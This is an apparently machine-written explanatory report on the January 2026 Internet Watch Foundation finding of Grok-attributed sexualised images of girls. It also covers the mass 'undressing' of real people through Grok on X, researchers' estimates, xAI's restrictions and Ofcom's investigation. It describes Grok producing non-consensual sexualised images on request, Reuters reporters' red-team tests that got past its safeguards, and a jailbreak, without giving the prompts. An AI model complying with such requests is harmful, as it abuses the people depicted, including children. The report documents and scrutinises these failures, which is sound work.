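# The Internet Watch Foundation's January 2026 finding of Grok-made child sexual imagery on a dark-web forum

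## What the Internet Watch Foundation found

On 7 January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that traces child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, announced that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, meaning a site that people reach through software that hides their identity. The images appeared to come from Grok, the AI chatbot and image generator that Elon Musk's company xAI develops. (xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

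The announcement came during a scandal over Grok's images on X, Musk's social network. Since late December 2025, X users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok had been posting the results in public. A researcher quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) put the rate at about 6,700 an hour. The forum images are related, but the IWF did not find them on X, and much of the confusion about the case comes from treating the two sets of pictures as one.

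### Who may look, and what is criminal

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which covers sexual or indecent imagery of anyone under 18, is a crime in the UK, so a journalist or academic who searched for it to check a story would risk prosecution. The IWF, a charity, has legal permission to view, assess and keep such material, according to its report on AI-made imagery, *Harm without limits* (2026). It is also one of the few organisations anywhere allowed to search for it, as Mickey Carroll (2026) noted for Sky News in *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok*. The IWF runs a hotline for reports from the public, and its analysts decide whether each item is criminal and how severe it is.

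Reporters could not lawfully inspect the images, so all press accounts of what they show rely on the IWF. The IWF also campaigns for tighter AI regulation and has AI developers among its members. Its campaigning is a reason to be careful with its warnings about where the technology is heading, but much less of a reason to doubt its grading of images, which its analysts do every day. They confirmed CSAM in 312,030 reports in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026).

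The UK grades indecent images of children in three categories. The IWF describes Category A as the most severe legal classification and Category B as the second. The BBC's *Elon Musk's Grok AI appears to have made child sexual imagery*, published on 8 January, explains that Category C is the lowest grade of material that is still criminal. An image that falls short of Category C is not CSAM, however sexualised it may look.

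The IWF notes that AI-made CSAM is illegal in the UK regardless of how realistic it is or how it was produced, and that making, possessing and distributing it are all offences. The charity rejects the idea that synthetic imagery is a harmless substitute. Offenders train image generators on photographs of real abuse, which harms those victims again, and the charity argues that the output feeds sexual interest in children and raises the risk of physical abuse. Laws differ in other countries. In the United States, the IWF reports, a district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, though not its production. When the IWF called the imagery "criminal" in January, it was therefore referring to UK law.

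People can use Grok through its own website and app (standalone Grok) or from inside X. Inside X, Grok can post a picture publicly as soon as it has made it. Federica Fedorczyk (2026), of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, singled out this feature as making the harm worse. Public posting also means that victims come across the images and researchers can count them. Standalone Grok returns the picture to the person who asked for it, and outsiders will normally learn of it only if that person passes it on.

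### The statement of 7 January

In a public statement, Ngaire Alexander, head of the IWF's hotline, said that analysts following up reports about Grok had discovered criminal imagery of children aged between 11 and 13. Because the imagery was computer-generated, the ages are best read as estimates based on the girls' appearance. Neither Carroll nor the BBC reports whether the pictures were altered photographs of real girls or showed girls who do not exist.

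The connection with Grok came from forum users, who Alexander said "claim they have used Grok Imagine", Grok's image and video generator, "to create the imagery". The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the users boasted of it. Alexander did not say whether they had used Grok through X or the standalone version, and the images' presence on the forum does not settle this, since they could have been saved from either and shared there.

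Alexander described the images as sexualised and partly undressed, and said they would count as Category C. One user then used the Grok imagery as a "jumping off point", in her words, to produce Category A video with a different AI tool. According to the BBC, xAI did not make the second tool. The BBC referred to a Category A "image" where Alexander's statement has "video", but "video" is the safer reading because Carroll quotes the statement directly and the BBC was paraphrasing. The most serious material therefore came from another developer's product, though it was based on Grok imagery if the users told the truth.

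Alexander also said the imagery her analysts had seen was "not on X itself". People had been sending the IWF pictures from X for days, but the BBC reported that, up to 8 January, analysts had not assessed any of them as meeting the legal definition of CSAM. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the forum images were clearly illegal, unlike anything the IWF had found from Grok on X.

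That offers limited reassurance about X, because it covers only the images people had reported by one date, from a total growing by thousands an hour. An image can also be unlawful without meeting the CSAM threshold. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, reminded MPs that sharing deepfake intimate images without consent, including images of people in their underwear, is a criminal offence.

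Several accounts nonetheless confused the two sets of images. Carroll, who quotes the statement accurately further down, opens by saying that the Grok content reported to the IWF had not crossed the legal threshold but now had. The reported content's status had not changed; analysts had found different content elsewhere. Carroll's headline also states as fact what Alexander had hedged. MLex's *X’s Grok linked to child sexual imagery, Internet Watch Foundation says* (2026) names X in its headline, though the text correctly places the images on the forum.

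The most consequential example came from the government. On 12 January, Kendall told the Commons that the content circulating on X was vile and illegal, then immediately cited the IWF's report of criminal imagery of children as young as 11. She did not explicitly say that those images had been on X, but few listeners could have understood her otherwise. In the same speech, she welcomed Ofcom's new investigation of the platform.

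### How firm is the link to Grok?

Two parts of the finding are solid: the images exist, and trained analysts with the legal authority to examine them judged them criminal. The public argument since then has given no reason to doubt either.

Alexander said the imagery "appears to have been created using the tool", citing forum users' claims that they had used Grok. NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) described images "that the users said was created by" Grok. Neither Carroll nor the BBC gives the number of images, describes any technical test of their origin, or mentions an arrest or a police inquiry into the people who posted them. The analysts may have had evidence that Alexander did not make public, but the attribution, based on what she did disclose, rests on the IWF's judgement that anonymous offenders were telling the truth.

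People on such forums brag, and they had a reason to name Grok, which was the most talked-about image generator in the world in the first week of January. But the claim that Grok was used is consistent with its public output. It was producing sexualised pictures of real people, and Carroll cites a Reuters analysis that found several cases involving children. The forum images went further than those, as NBC News observed, but not so far that the claim is hard to believe. It is also hard to see what a user who hadn't used Grok would gain by crediting it with the milder images while using another tool for the worse ones.

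Closer inspection of the images probably would not have shown whether Grok made them. The IWF says AI-made abuse imagery is now often indistinguishable from photographs, and that its experts can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the scene never took place. Telling one company's generator from another's by eye must therefore be even less reliable. Files sometimes carry hidden data recording which software made them, but the IWF warns that this data can often be removed entirely, which makes an image's origin harder to trace.

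Intact file data, a device seized by police, or xAI's own records would be stronger evidence. Grok runs as an online service, so xAI could check what it produced if it kept the logs. Grok probably made the Category C images, but without such evidence, nobody has publicly shown that it did.

### Musk's "literally zero"

On 14 January, a week after the IWF's announcement, Musk said that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok.

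Musk's statement, read literally, can be true alongside everything Alexander said. He spoke only of what he knew, and he may not have known about the images her analysts had found. He also said "naked", while the IWF had described partially nude images and graded them as criminal, in Category C. The IWF's finding would therefore stand even if Grok had never produced a fully naked image of a child.

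As an answer to the IWF, though, Musk's statement is hard to believe if taken literally. By then the finding had been in the international press for a week, the BBC had asked X and xAI for comment, and Kendall had raised it in Parliament two days earlier. Musk may not have believed the forum users, which would have been defensible given how thin the public evidence was, but then the honest claim would have been that the attribution was unproven. If he meant that Grok had made no such images, he was contradicting the IWF's judgement.

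The IWF's statement carries more weight than Musk's. The IWF reported material its staff had examined, and hedged the one part they could not confirm. Musk said only that he knew of no such imagery, which is little evidence that none existed unless someone had searched for it. His "zero" also seems inconsistent with his earlier warning that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, since that warning would have little purpose if Grok could not make such content.

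### The find in the IWF's own figures

The IWF has monitored AI-generated imagery since early 2023. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The charity had reported 3,440 videos in January. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, compared with 43% of criminal non-AI videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

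The IWF announced in October 2026 that it had found more AI-generated abuse images between January and June than in all of 2025, some of them of children under two. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. Both count only still images, so comparing 6,310 with the 8,029, which includes videos, would wrongly suggest a slowdown. Subtracting the videos from the 8,029 leaves 4,586 stills. The small difference between that and 4,512 may mean that the charity's counts vary slightly with the date and the definition.

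These figures cover only the material that analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where analysts looked and what people sent them. The 2025 total of 8,029 was 14% higher than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), which puts 2024 at roughly 7,000 items, nearly all of them stills. If the IWF counted both years on the same basis, the number of AI stills it found fell by about a third in 2025. Over the same period, The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) recorded a rise from 193 to 491 in the number of reports containing realistic AI imagery. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a report can be a single picture or a page holding hundreds. Neither measures how much of this material exists.

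The IWF also runs Report Remove with the helpline Childline, a service that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked or taken down. It received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery*, a summary of the IWF's figures. These reports are closer to the harm at issue in the X scandal, where people altered pictures of real children. But the children only suspected that the images were faked, and a faked image may come from any editing tool, with or without AI.

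None of these totals shows how much Grok contributed, because they are not broken down by the tool that made the images. The data that would identify the tool is so often missing that it is doubtful anyone could sort the images with confidence. The rise in the first half of 2026 coincided with the Grok scandal, but reports had been growing since well before it. The IWF says that during this period single applications came to do what had once taken several tools and some technical skill. The forum images could be only a handful of the 6,310, but nobody can work out the fraction because the IWF's January statement gave no number for them.

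Fewer than one in 600 of the reports in which the IWF confirmed CSAM in 2025 contained realistic AI imagery. The January find was also not unusually severe by the IWF's standards. It consisted of Category C stills, at a time when the IWF's analysts were seeing thousands of Category A videos. It drew attention because it involved Grok, a mass-market product available to anyone with an X account. Alexander complained that tools like Grok risked "bringing sexual AI imagery of children into the mainstream".

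### The demand for testing before release

The IWF's remedy is to make developers prove that a model is safe before the public gets it. UK law stood in the way. As the IWF explained nine days after the Grok announcement, a tester who tried to find out whether a model would produce CSAM could commit an offence if it did. That held for the charity's own staff and for a developer's safety team alike, and it helps to explain why nobody outside xAI answered the forum users' claim in the obvious way, by trying Grok and seeing. (Such a test would have shown what Grok could make. It could not have shown that Grok made those particular images.)

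In November 2025 the government had proposed a legal defence that would let designated bodies, including the IWF and AI developers, test models for this purpose. The charity welcomed the proposal. In *Harm without limits*, it also offered to act as an independent auditor at every stage of development, before and after launch, and called for governments to set the standards that models must meet. A survey it published alongside the report found that 82% of UK adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

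Testing is permitted but not required, so the IWF hardened its demands over the year. In August it was calling on companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release, according to ESCB's summary. By October its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, was backing MPs and peers who wanted "binding legislation on AI". In Pandey's report, she said technology companies must make tools that offenders "cannot" use for this purpose. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that "nothing is off the table" and that the government would judge any proposal by whether it made the British people safer.

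## What researchers and reporters measured, and how xAI responded

Reports of people using Grok to undress women in photographs go back to May 2025. In August xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to standalone Grok, and that same month several groups warned the company about its image tools in a letter. Tyler Johnston, whose AI watchdog The Midas Project signed the letter, recalled in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) that it had warned that xAI's image generation was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

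The practice took off in late December, after xAI released a new feature for altering pictures. On New Year's Eve, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The Grok account on X published 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Requests were already climbing, so Musk may have done more to speed up the trend than to start it.

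In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned the Grok account. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. Only about a quarter of the mentions asked for a picture, but the pattern matches what victims described. A woman posted a photo, a stranger tagged Grok underneath, and the altered version appeared in the same thread.

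### Counting the images on X

Because Grok's replies on X were public, outsiders could collect them, and firms that gather X posts in bulk could supply totals. Access was still uneven. Marsh, of AlgorithmWatch, complained in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked the organisation's research on the problem.

Reuters made one of the first counts. On 2 January its reporters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok and found 102 attempts to have it edit photographs to show people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the targets were young women, but the reporters could not establish the ages of most of them. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone who collected posts days later, as Bouchaud did, would have missed whatever users or X had already deleted.

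Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, tracked Grok's account on X for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and calculated a rate of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reported that the five other leading websites for such content "averaged 79" an hour. Heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treated 79 as the five sites' combined output, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs. If each site averaged 79, the ratio would be closer to 17.

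Conger and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the set were sexual images of women, from which they estimated a total of 1.8 million among the 4.4 million images. That averages about 8,300 an hour over nine days, fairly close to Oh's figure for a single day, although the two analyses used different methods.

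The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, estimated a higher total of three million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January and, with the help of an AI tool, classified 65% as sexualised. CCDH has a history of conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was pending in January. The newspaper's separate analysis also found at least a million sexualised images, counting only those of women, so there is little reason to think CCDH invented the scale.

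Much of the disagreement over percentages comes from differing definitions. Bouchaud found "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images, while Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%. CCDH's definition, as given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covered realistic images of people in sexual positions or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, so an ordinary beach picture could count.

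CCDH's figure of three million images is not a count of victims. CCDH did not look at the requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* also noted that adult performers were having Grok undress their own photos to get attention. The Guardian reported that a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined roughly 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual alterations to the clothing of real women or minors. That is good evidence that the abuse was common, but 500 posts are too few to establish what share of the millions of images it accounted for.

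### How many of the images showed children?

Bouchaud had Google's Gemini model estimate the age of the people in the 20,000 images. About 2% of the images, or some 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This figure includes people who looked 18, and were therefore counted although 18-year-olds are adults, and it covers all kinds of images, including innocent ones. Bouchaud examined this subset by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample.

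A follow-up brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), changed "18 or younger" to "under 18" but added a footnote saying that the people were not necessarily in minimal attire. The Independent's headline, *X users generating sexual images of children as young as 13*, did not reflect that caveat. In the story, AI Forensics' head of research said only that at least 2% of the images related "to some degree" to people who looked under 18.

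CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample of 20,000. That is about 0.5% of the sample, and applying that share to 4.6 million images on X gives an estimate of 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces this calculation. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X. With so few cases, sampling error alone could place the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every image correctly.

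Age is harder to determine. The researchers seldom knew the true age of a real girl in a photograph, and an invented figure has no true age. If CCDH mistook ten young adults for minors, its estimate would be about 2,300 too high, and if it missed ten minors, the estimate would be too low by the same amount. CCDH's rate was three times Bouchaud's, but this doesn't discredit either result, because Bouchaud's period ended on 1 January, before most of the surge, and the two used different definitions.

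Neither group graded images by the UK's legal categories, and Bouchaud expressly offered no legal assessment. A picture of a child in swimwear can meet CCDH's definition without reaching Category C. Bouchaud documented outputs made from a teenager's photograph that went well beyond revealing clothing, so some of the 23,000 images would probably qualify as CSAM, but how many is unknown.

In the statement that SpaceDaily carried, CCDH said Grok "is estimated to have generated" the images and that 23,000 of them "appear to depict children". The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) drops both qualifications, stating that Grok made three million sexualised deepfakes, "including 23,000 depicting children". The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* went further, saying researchers had found Grok creating "child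 sexual abuse material every 41 seconds". The 41-second figure is eleven days divided by 23,338, which was an estimate of how many images appeared to show children in revealing clothes, not a count of crimes.

A complaint against xAI, as described in Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*, kept the words "estimating" and "appeared" but also put CCDH's sample at 200,000, ten times its real size. Indicator's mistake instead made Grok look better, because it reported Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for 24 hours.

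### Standalone Grok

Nobody could produce comparable numbers for standalone Grok, which has no public stream of replies to sample. Researchers could see only pictures and videos at public links, some of which Google had indexed. AI Forensics recovered about 800 of them, and Wired reported the results on 7 January. The material was far more explicit than what Grok was posting on X, and almost 10% of it appeared to be realistic sexual content involving very young people.

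About eighty items of that kind would be more serious than almost anything the researchers described on X. But they cannot be used to estimate how much standalone Grok produced in total, which only xAI knows. The 800 were only those that had become publicly visible, and people who make links to their creations may differ from those who keep them private. AI Forensics later reviewed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok, found mostly nudity or sexual activity, and passed content showing suspected minors to French regulators and Point de Contact, a French reporting hotline.

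These cases are only suspected because apparent age is a matter of judgement here, as it is on X. But if AI Forensics judged even a few of them correctly, Grok Imagine could make worse imagery than the Category C pictures that forum users said they made with it, which makes their claim more plausible.

### From warnings to restrictions

Several early reports treated Grok's own posts as the company's response. The account posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them," and Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, took this as a sign that Grok was looking for solutions. Another post apologised for a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. A user had asked Grok to write that apology, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out, and xAI itself had issued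 none. Because a chatbot will write an apology on request, the post is not evidence of what xAI knew or was fixing. Reuters asked xAI about sexualised images of children and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies."

On 3 January Musk warned that users would be punished for illegal content, but the warning did not change Grok's behaviour. Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that Grok was still producing the images, and Oh's count of 6,700 an hour also dates from after the warning. The threat depended on X enforcing its rules, and at least one victim saw little enforcement. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her and heard nothing back. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X found no violation.

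On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users. According to AI Forensics, verified users had accounted for 22% of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users kept making images at the same rate, the limit would have cut the account's output by almost four-fifths. Paying users could still undress people in images, and non-payers could still alter pictures with X's separate "Edit image" button or in standalone Grok. AI Forensics accused X of having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

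The most substantial change came on 14 January, later on the day of Musk's "literally zero" remark. X announced that users, including paying ones, could no longer use the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that this ban applied worldwide, while X blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. The announcement did not cover standalone Grok, and PBS reported that same week that it was still generating explicit images.

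AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, and attributed the drop to new safeguards. Much of the drop must have come before the announcement, which makes it harder to credit the announcement itself. xAI may have quietly tightened its filters beforehand, or the paywall may have driven away the people making most of these requests. Indicator had also predicted that the craze would fade by itself. But a filter seems more likely than a loss of interest, because by 22 January Conger and colleagues found that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis while still producing leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

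Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok by uploading ordinary photographs of themselves and asking for sexualised versions, pretending that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. In the first round, which Dev.ua dates to 14–16 January, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts. Part of that round may have come before the new limits took effect. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had described the person as vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they wanted to degrade the person. According to TechStory, Grok produced the images in 29 of 43 attempts in a second round, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined such requests.

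Grok called the request inappropriate only seven times, and its other failures included errors and pictures of somebody else, Irish Examiner reported. The reporters chose their requests to probe for weakness, so the 82% and 67% success rates apply to their test and not to ordinary use. All nine were also adults, so the test has no direct bearing on images of children. It does show that the protections xAI had announced for X did not cover every way of using Grok. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) likewise found that the new measures blocked the more obvious requests but remained flimsy.

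By 19 March xAI had restricted Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on the website and app too. Subscribers are easier to trace than anonymous free users, which may deter some from misusing it, but the restriction does not change what the generator can make. Outside researchers have not published a before-and-after count for this restriction like the one AI Forensics made for X.

In June, Wired reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. The subjects included well-known women. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that xAI removed the links Wired had found. The review is stronger evidence of what xAI was hosting in June than of what Grok would generate at that time, since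 images can stay online long after they are made. The latest published test is from July, when the AI security company Mindgard got Grok to produce nude images of women, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The same weakness affected ChatGPT.

### xAI's defence

xAI puts the blame on the people who misuse Grok. In July it sued a user who, it alleged, had turned photographs of adults and children into explicit deepfakes. It called his conduct "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends", in the passage that Quartz (2026) quotes. The suit also contains the company's main evidence of enforcement. During 2026, xAI said, it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, leading to at least 244 arrests, as KRDO reported.

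Those large numbers are evidence against any suggestion that the company did nothing. But they don't separate images that Grok made from images that users uploaded, so they can't show how much CSAM Grok generated. The lawsuit is also hard to reconcile with Musk's "literally zero" statement, because six months later his company told a court that somebody had used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of children.

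In November, responding to lawsuits by two US states, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said that neither such content nor non-consensual explicit images had any place on X or in Grok. It said "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image and video generator and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections, according to Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The company also said it suspends accounts, notifies the police and wants offenders prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

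The point about bad actors is partly right. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*, which analysed X data from 7 January, found that a few prolific posters were behind a substantial part of the abuse, and it recovered at least partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. But AI Forensics stresses that plain requests were enough on X in early January, whereas "found ways to misuse" suggests that people had to get around something. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users, too many to blame on a handful of determined offenders. Rival chatbots also refused the requests that Grok accepted in Reuters' test, so xAI could have chosen stricter settings. According to Indicator, CNN reported that Musk had expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools at a meeting before the surge.

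Whether xAI acted promptly depends on which event you count from. X banned the edits eleven days after Musk's warning, which is fairly quick for a product change, but about five months after the groups' letter and eight months after the first reports. Standalone Grok still accepted many of Reuters' requests after the ban.

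## What Ofcom and the UK government did

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that obliges social networks, search engines and some other online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Crowther reported in *Ofcom launches formal investigation* that more than 30 MPs and peers had written in November 2025, before the scandal, calling for an urgent Ofcom investigation into whether X was breaking the Act.

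### From first contact to formal investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, two days before the IWF's announcement, and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X replied by the deadline, and xAI responded the same day. On 12 January, after a rapid review of the evidence, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom's announcement concerned images that people had created and shared through the Grok account on X, not those on the dark-web forum.

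Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X referred the BBC to its earlier warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This warning doesn't settle whether X complied with the Act, which puts duties on the service that X can breach even if it punishes every offending user.

A week after opening the case, Ofcom began sending X legally binding requests for information. Companies must answer these accurately, completely and on time, or risk a fine. Ofcom can use them to request figures that outside researchers could only estimate, such as how many images X removed and how quickly. Ofcom also announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, in which researchers would use accounts and devices controlled by the regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.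 By then X had restricted image editing, so the audit is better evidence of how the new limits worked than of what went wrong in early January.

The public has seen almost none of this evidence. When someone requested Ofcom's January correspondence with X, Ofcom replied that the law forbids it, with narrow exceptions, to disclose information about a business that it obtained through its regulatory work (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). For the same reason, it would not say whether X had submitted a risk assessment.

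### The duties and the penalties

Ofcom judges whether X took appropriate steps to protect people in the UK. It describes itself as "not a censor" and leaves platforms to decide which posts break the law. It could therefore find a breach without showing that any particular image was CSAM, and a handful of illegal images would not be enough to prove a breach.

The case initially covered several duties. X had to assess the risk of UK users encountering illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep them from seeing the most serious kinds, including CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery, and remove illegal content swiftly once it knew of it. It also had to assess the risks to children and use highly effective age checks to keep them away from pornography. The duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025 and the duties to protect children since July 2025, well before the surge.

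A platform has a duty to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service, and the December surge took off after xAI released a new feature for altering pictures. If that feature counts as a significant change to X, the company should have a document, dated before the launch, that considers how people might abuse it. It would be much easier to prove that this document was missing or perfunctory than that the company failed to remove images fast enough. Platforms do not have to send these assessments to Ofcom unless it formally asks for them, so outsiders cannot check.

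Ofcom can order a company to comply or to remedy the harm, and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can also ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment providers or advertisers to stop dealing with a platform, or internet providers to block access to it in the UK, but only where the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people there.

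### The gap for standalone Grok

In January Ofcom was also considering whether to investigate xAI. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that it was not investigating the company and that, because of how the Act treats chatbots, it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok.

The Act broadly covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things, and it only partly covers a chatbot that does one of them. If a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, for example, the Act covers the search results but generally not a picture that the chatbot generates without searching. It covers such a picture only if users can share it with other users of the chatbot or if it is pornographic. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must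 keep children from seeing it.

If a forum user privately made a sexual image of a girl with Grok Imagine on the standalone site and then posted it on the forum, he committed one crime under UK law by making it and another by distributing it. The forum lets people share content, so its operators may have duties under the Act if the site has sufficient links with the UK, though Ofcom would struggle to fine people who hide their identities. xAI, which supplied the generator, had no duty under the illegal-content rules to prevent him from making the image. The pornography rules would not have stopped an adult offender either, because he would pass an age check.

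If he instead asked the Grok account on X for the same image and Grok posted it in a public reply, other users could come across it. X must take proportionate measures to prevent that, and must take the image down swiftly once it knows about it. The crime is the same, but in this case a company has duties that Ofcom can enforce.

It is less clear whether Ofcom can act if a user made the image with Grok inside X but never posted it there. X must also manage the risk that people will use its service to commit the most serious offences, including those involving CSAM, so Ofcom could argue that this duty covers private creation inside X. The IWF did not say which version of Grok the forum users had used, so outsiders cannot tell whether Ofcom's powers cover their images.

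AI Forensics found standalone Grok's output through public links, which complicates matters further because a page that anyone can open looks a lot like sharing. Ofcom's February statement did not address those links. Ofcom may have concluded that a public page is different from users sharing content inside a service, but it has not published that reasoning.

Ofcom left open one possible case against xAI, over whether standalone Grok's age checks for pornography are strong enough. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes a similar case that Ofcom has brought against Novi, an AI company that runs a companion chatbot. Such a case against xAI could protect children from seeing explicit images, but it would do little for children whose photographs adults alter.

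### A narrower case and no finding

Ofcom warned in February that investigations like this typically take months. In May X promised to do more about illegal hate and terrorist content, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that those commitments were separate from the Grok case.

On 14 October, Ofcom reported that it had found a fault in X's age checks, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The fault let accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults open age-gated pornography, but only under specific conditions. It was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

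Ofcom then set aside its examination of the duties to protect children from harmful content and concentrated on illegal content. It made no finding on the duties it set aside and may return to them. The part of the case closest to the IWF's concerns is still open because CSAM is illegal content. The part about non-consensual intimate imagery, which covers most of what the victims on X complained of, is also still open.

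If Ofcom decides it has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, its next step is to issue a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out its view and the evidence for it. X can then respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision.

By 2 December 2026, nearly eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not published such a notice or ruled on whether X broke the law. Its case page still listed the investigation as open, and the further update it aimed to publish before the end of the year had not appeared. A final decision before 2027 is therefore very unlikely.

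People disagree about whether that is too slow. On the day the investigation opened, Liz Kendall, then the minister responsible, said the public and the victims "will not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio, *Ofcom investigating X after reports AI chatbot Grok used to create sexualised*). Ofcom says a rushed decision might not survive a legal challenge, and it has reason to worry. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that Meta had sued the regulator three times and that its head of legal was in court that week against lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X.

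Cheshire was less convincing about Grok. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he gave "What did Grok actually do with nudification?" as an example of a question that is hard to answer, and said the problem "just appeared". The practice was already months old by January, though its scale was new.

### The argument over blocking X

Ministers wanted Ofcom to be ready to use all its powers against X, including applying to have it blocked. They argued that the imagery was illegal, that any company serving people in the UK must obey UK law, and that victims were suffering while X decided what to do. The threat of a block also gives a regulator leverage over a company that might treat a fine as a business expense. Musk accused the government of censorship.

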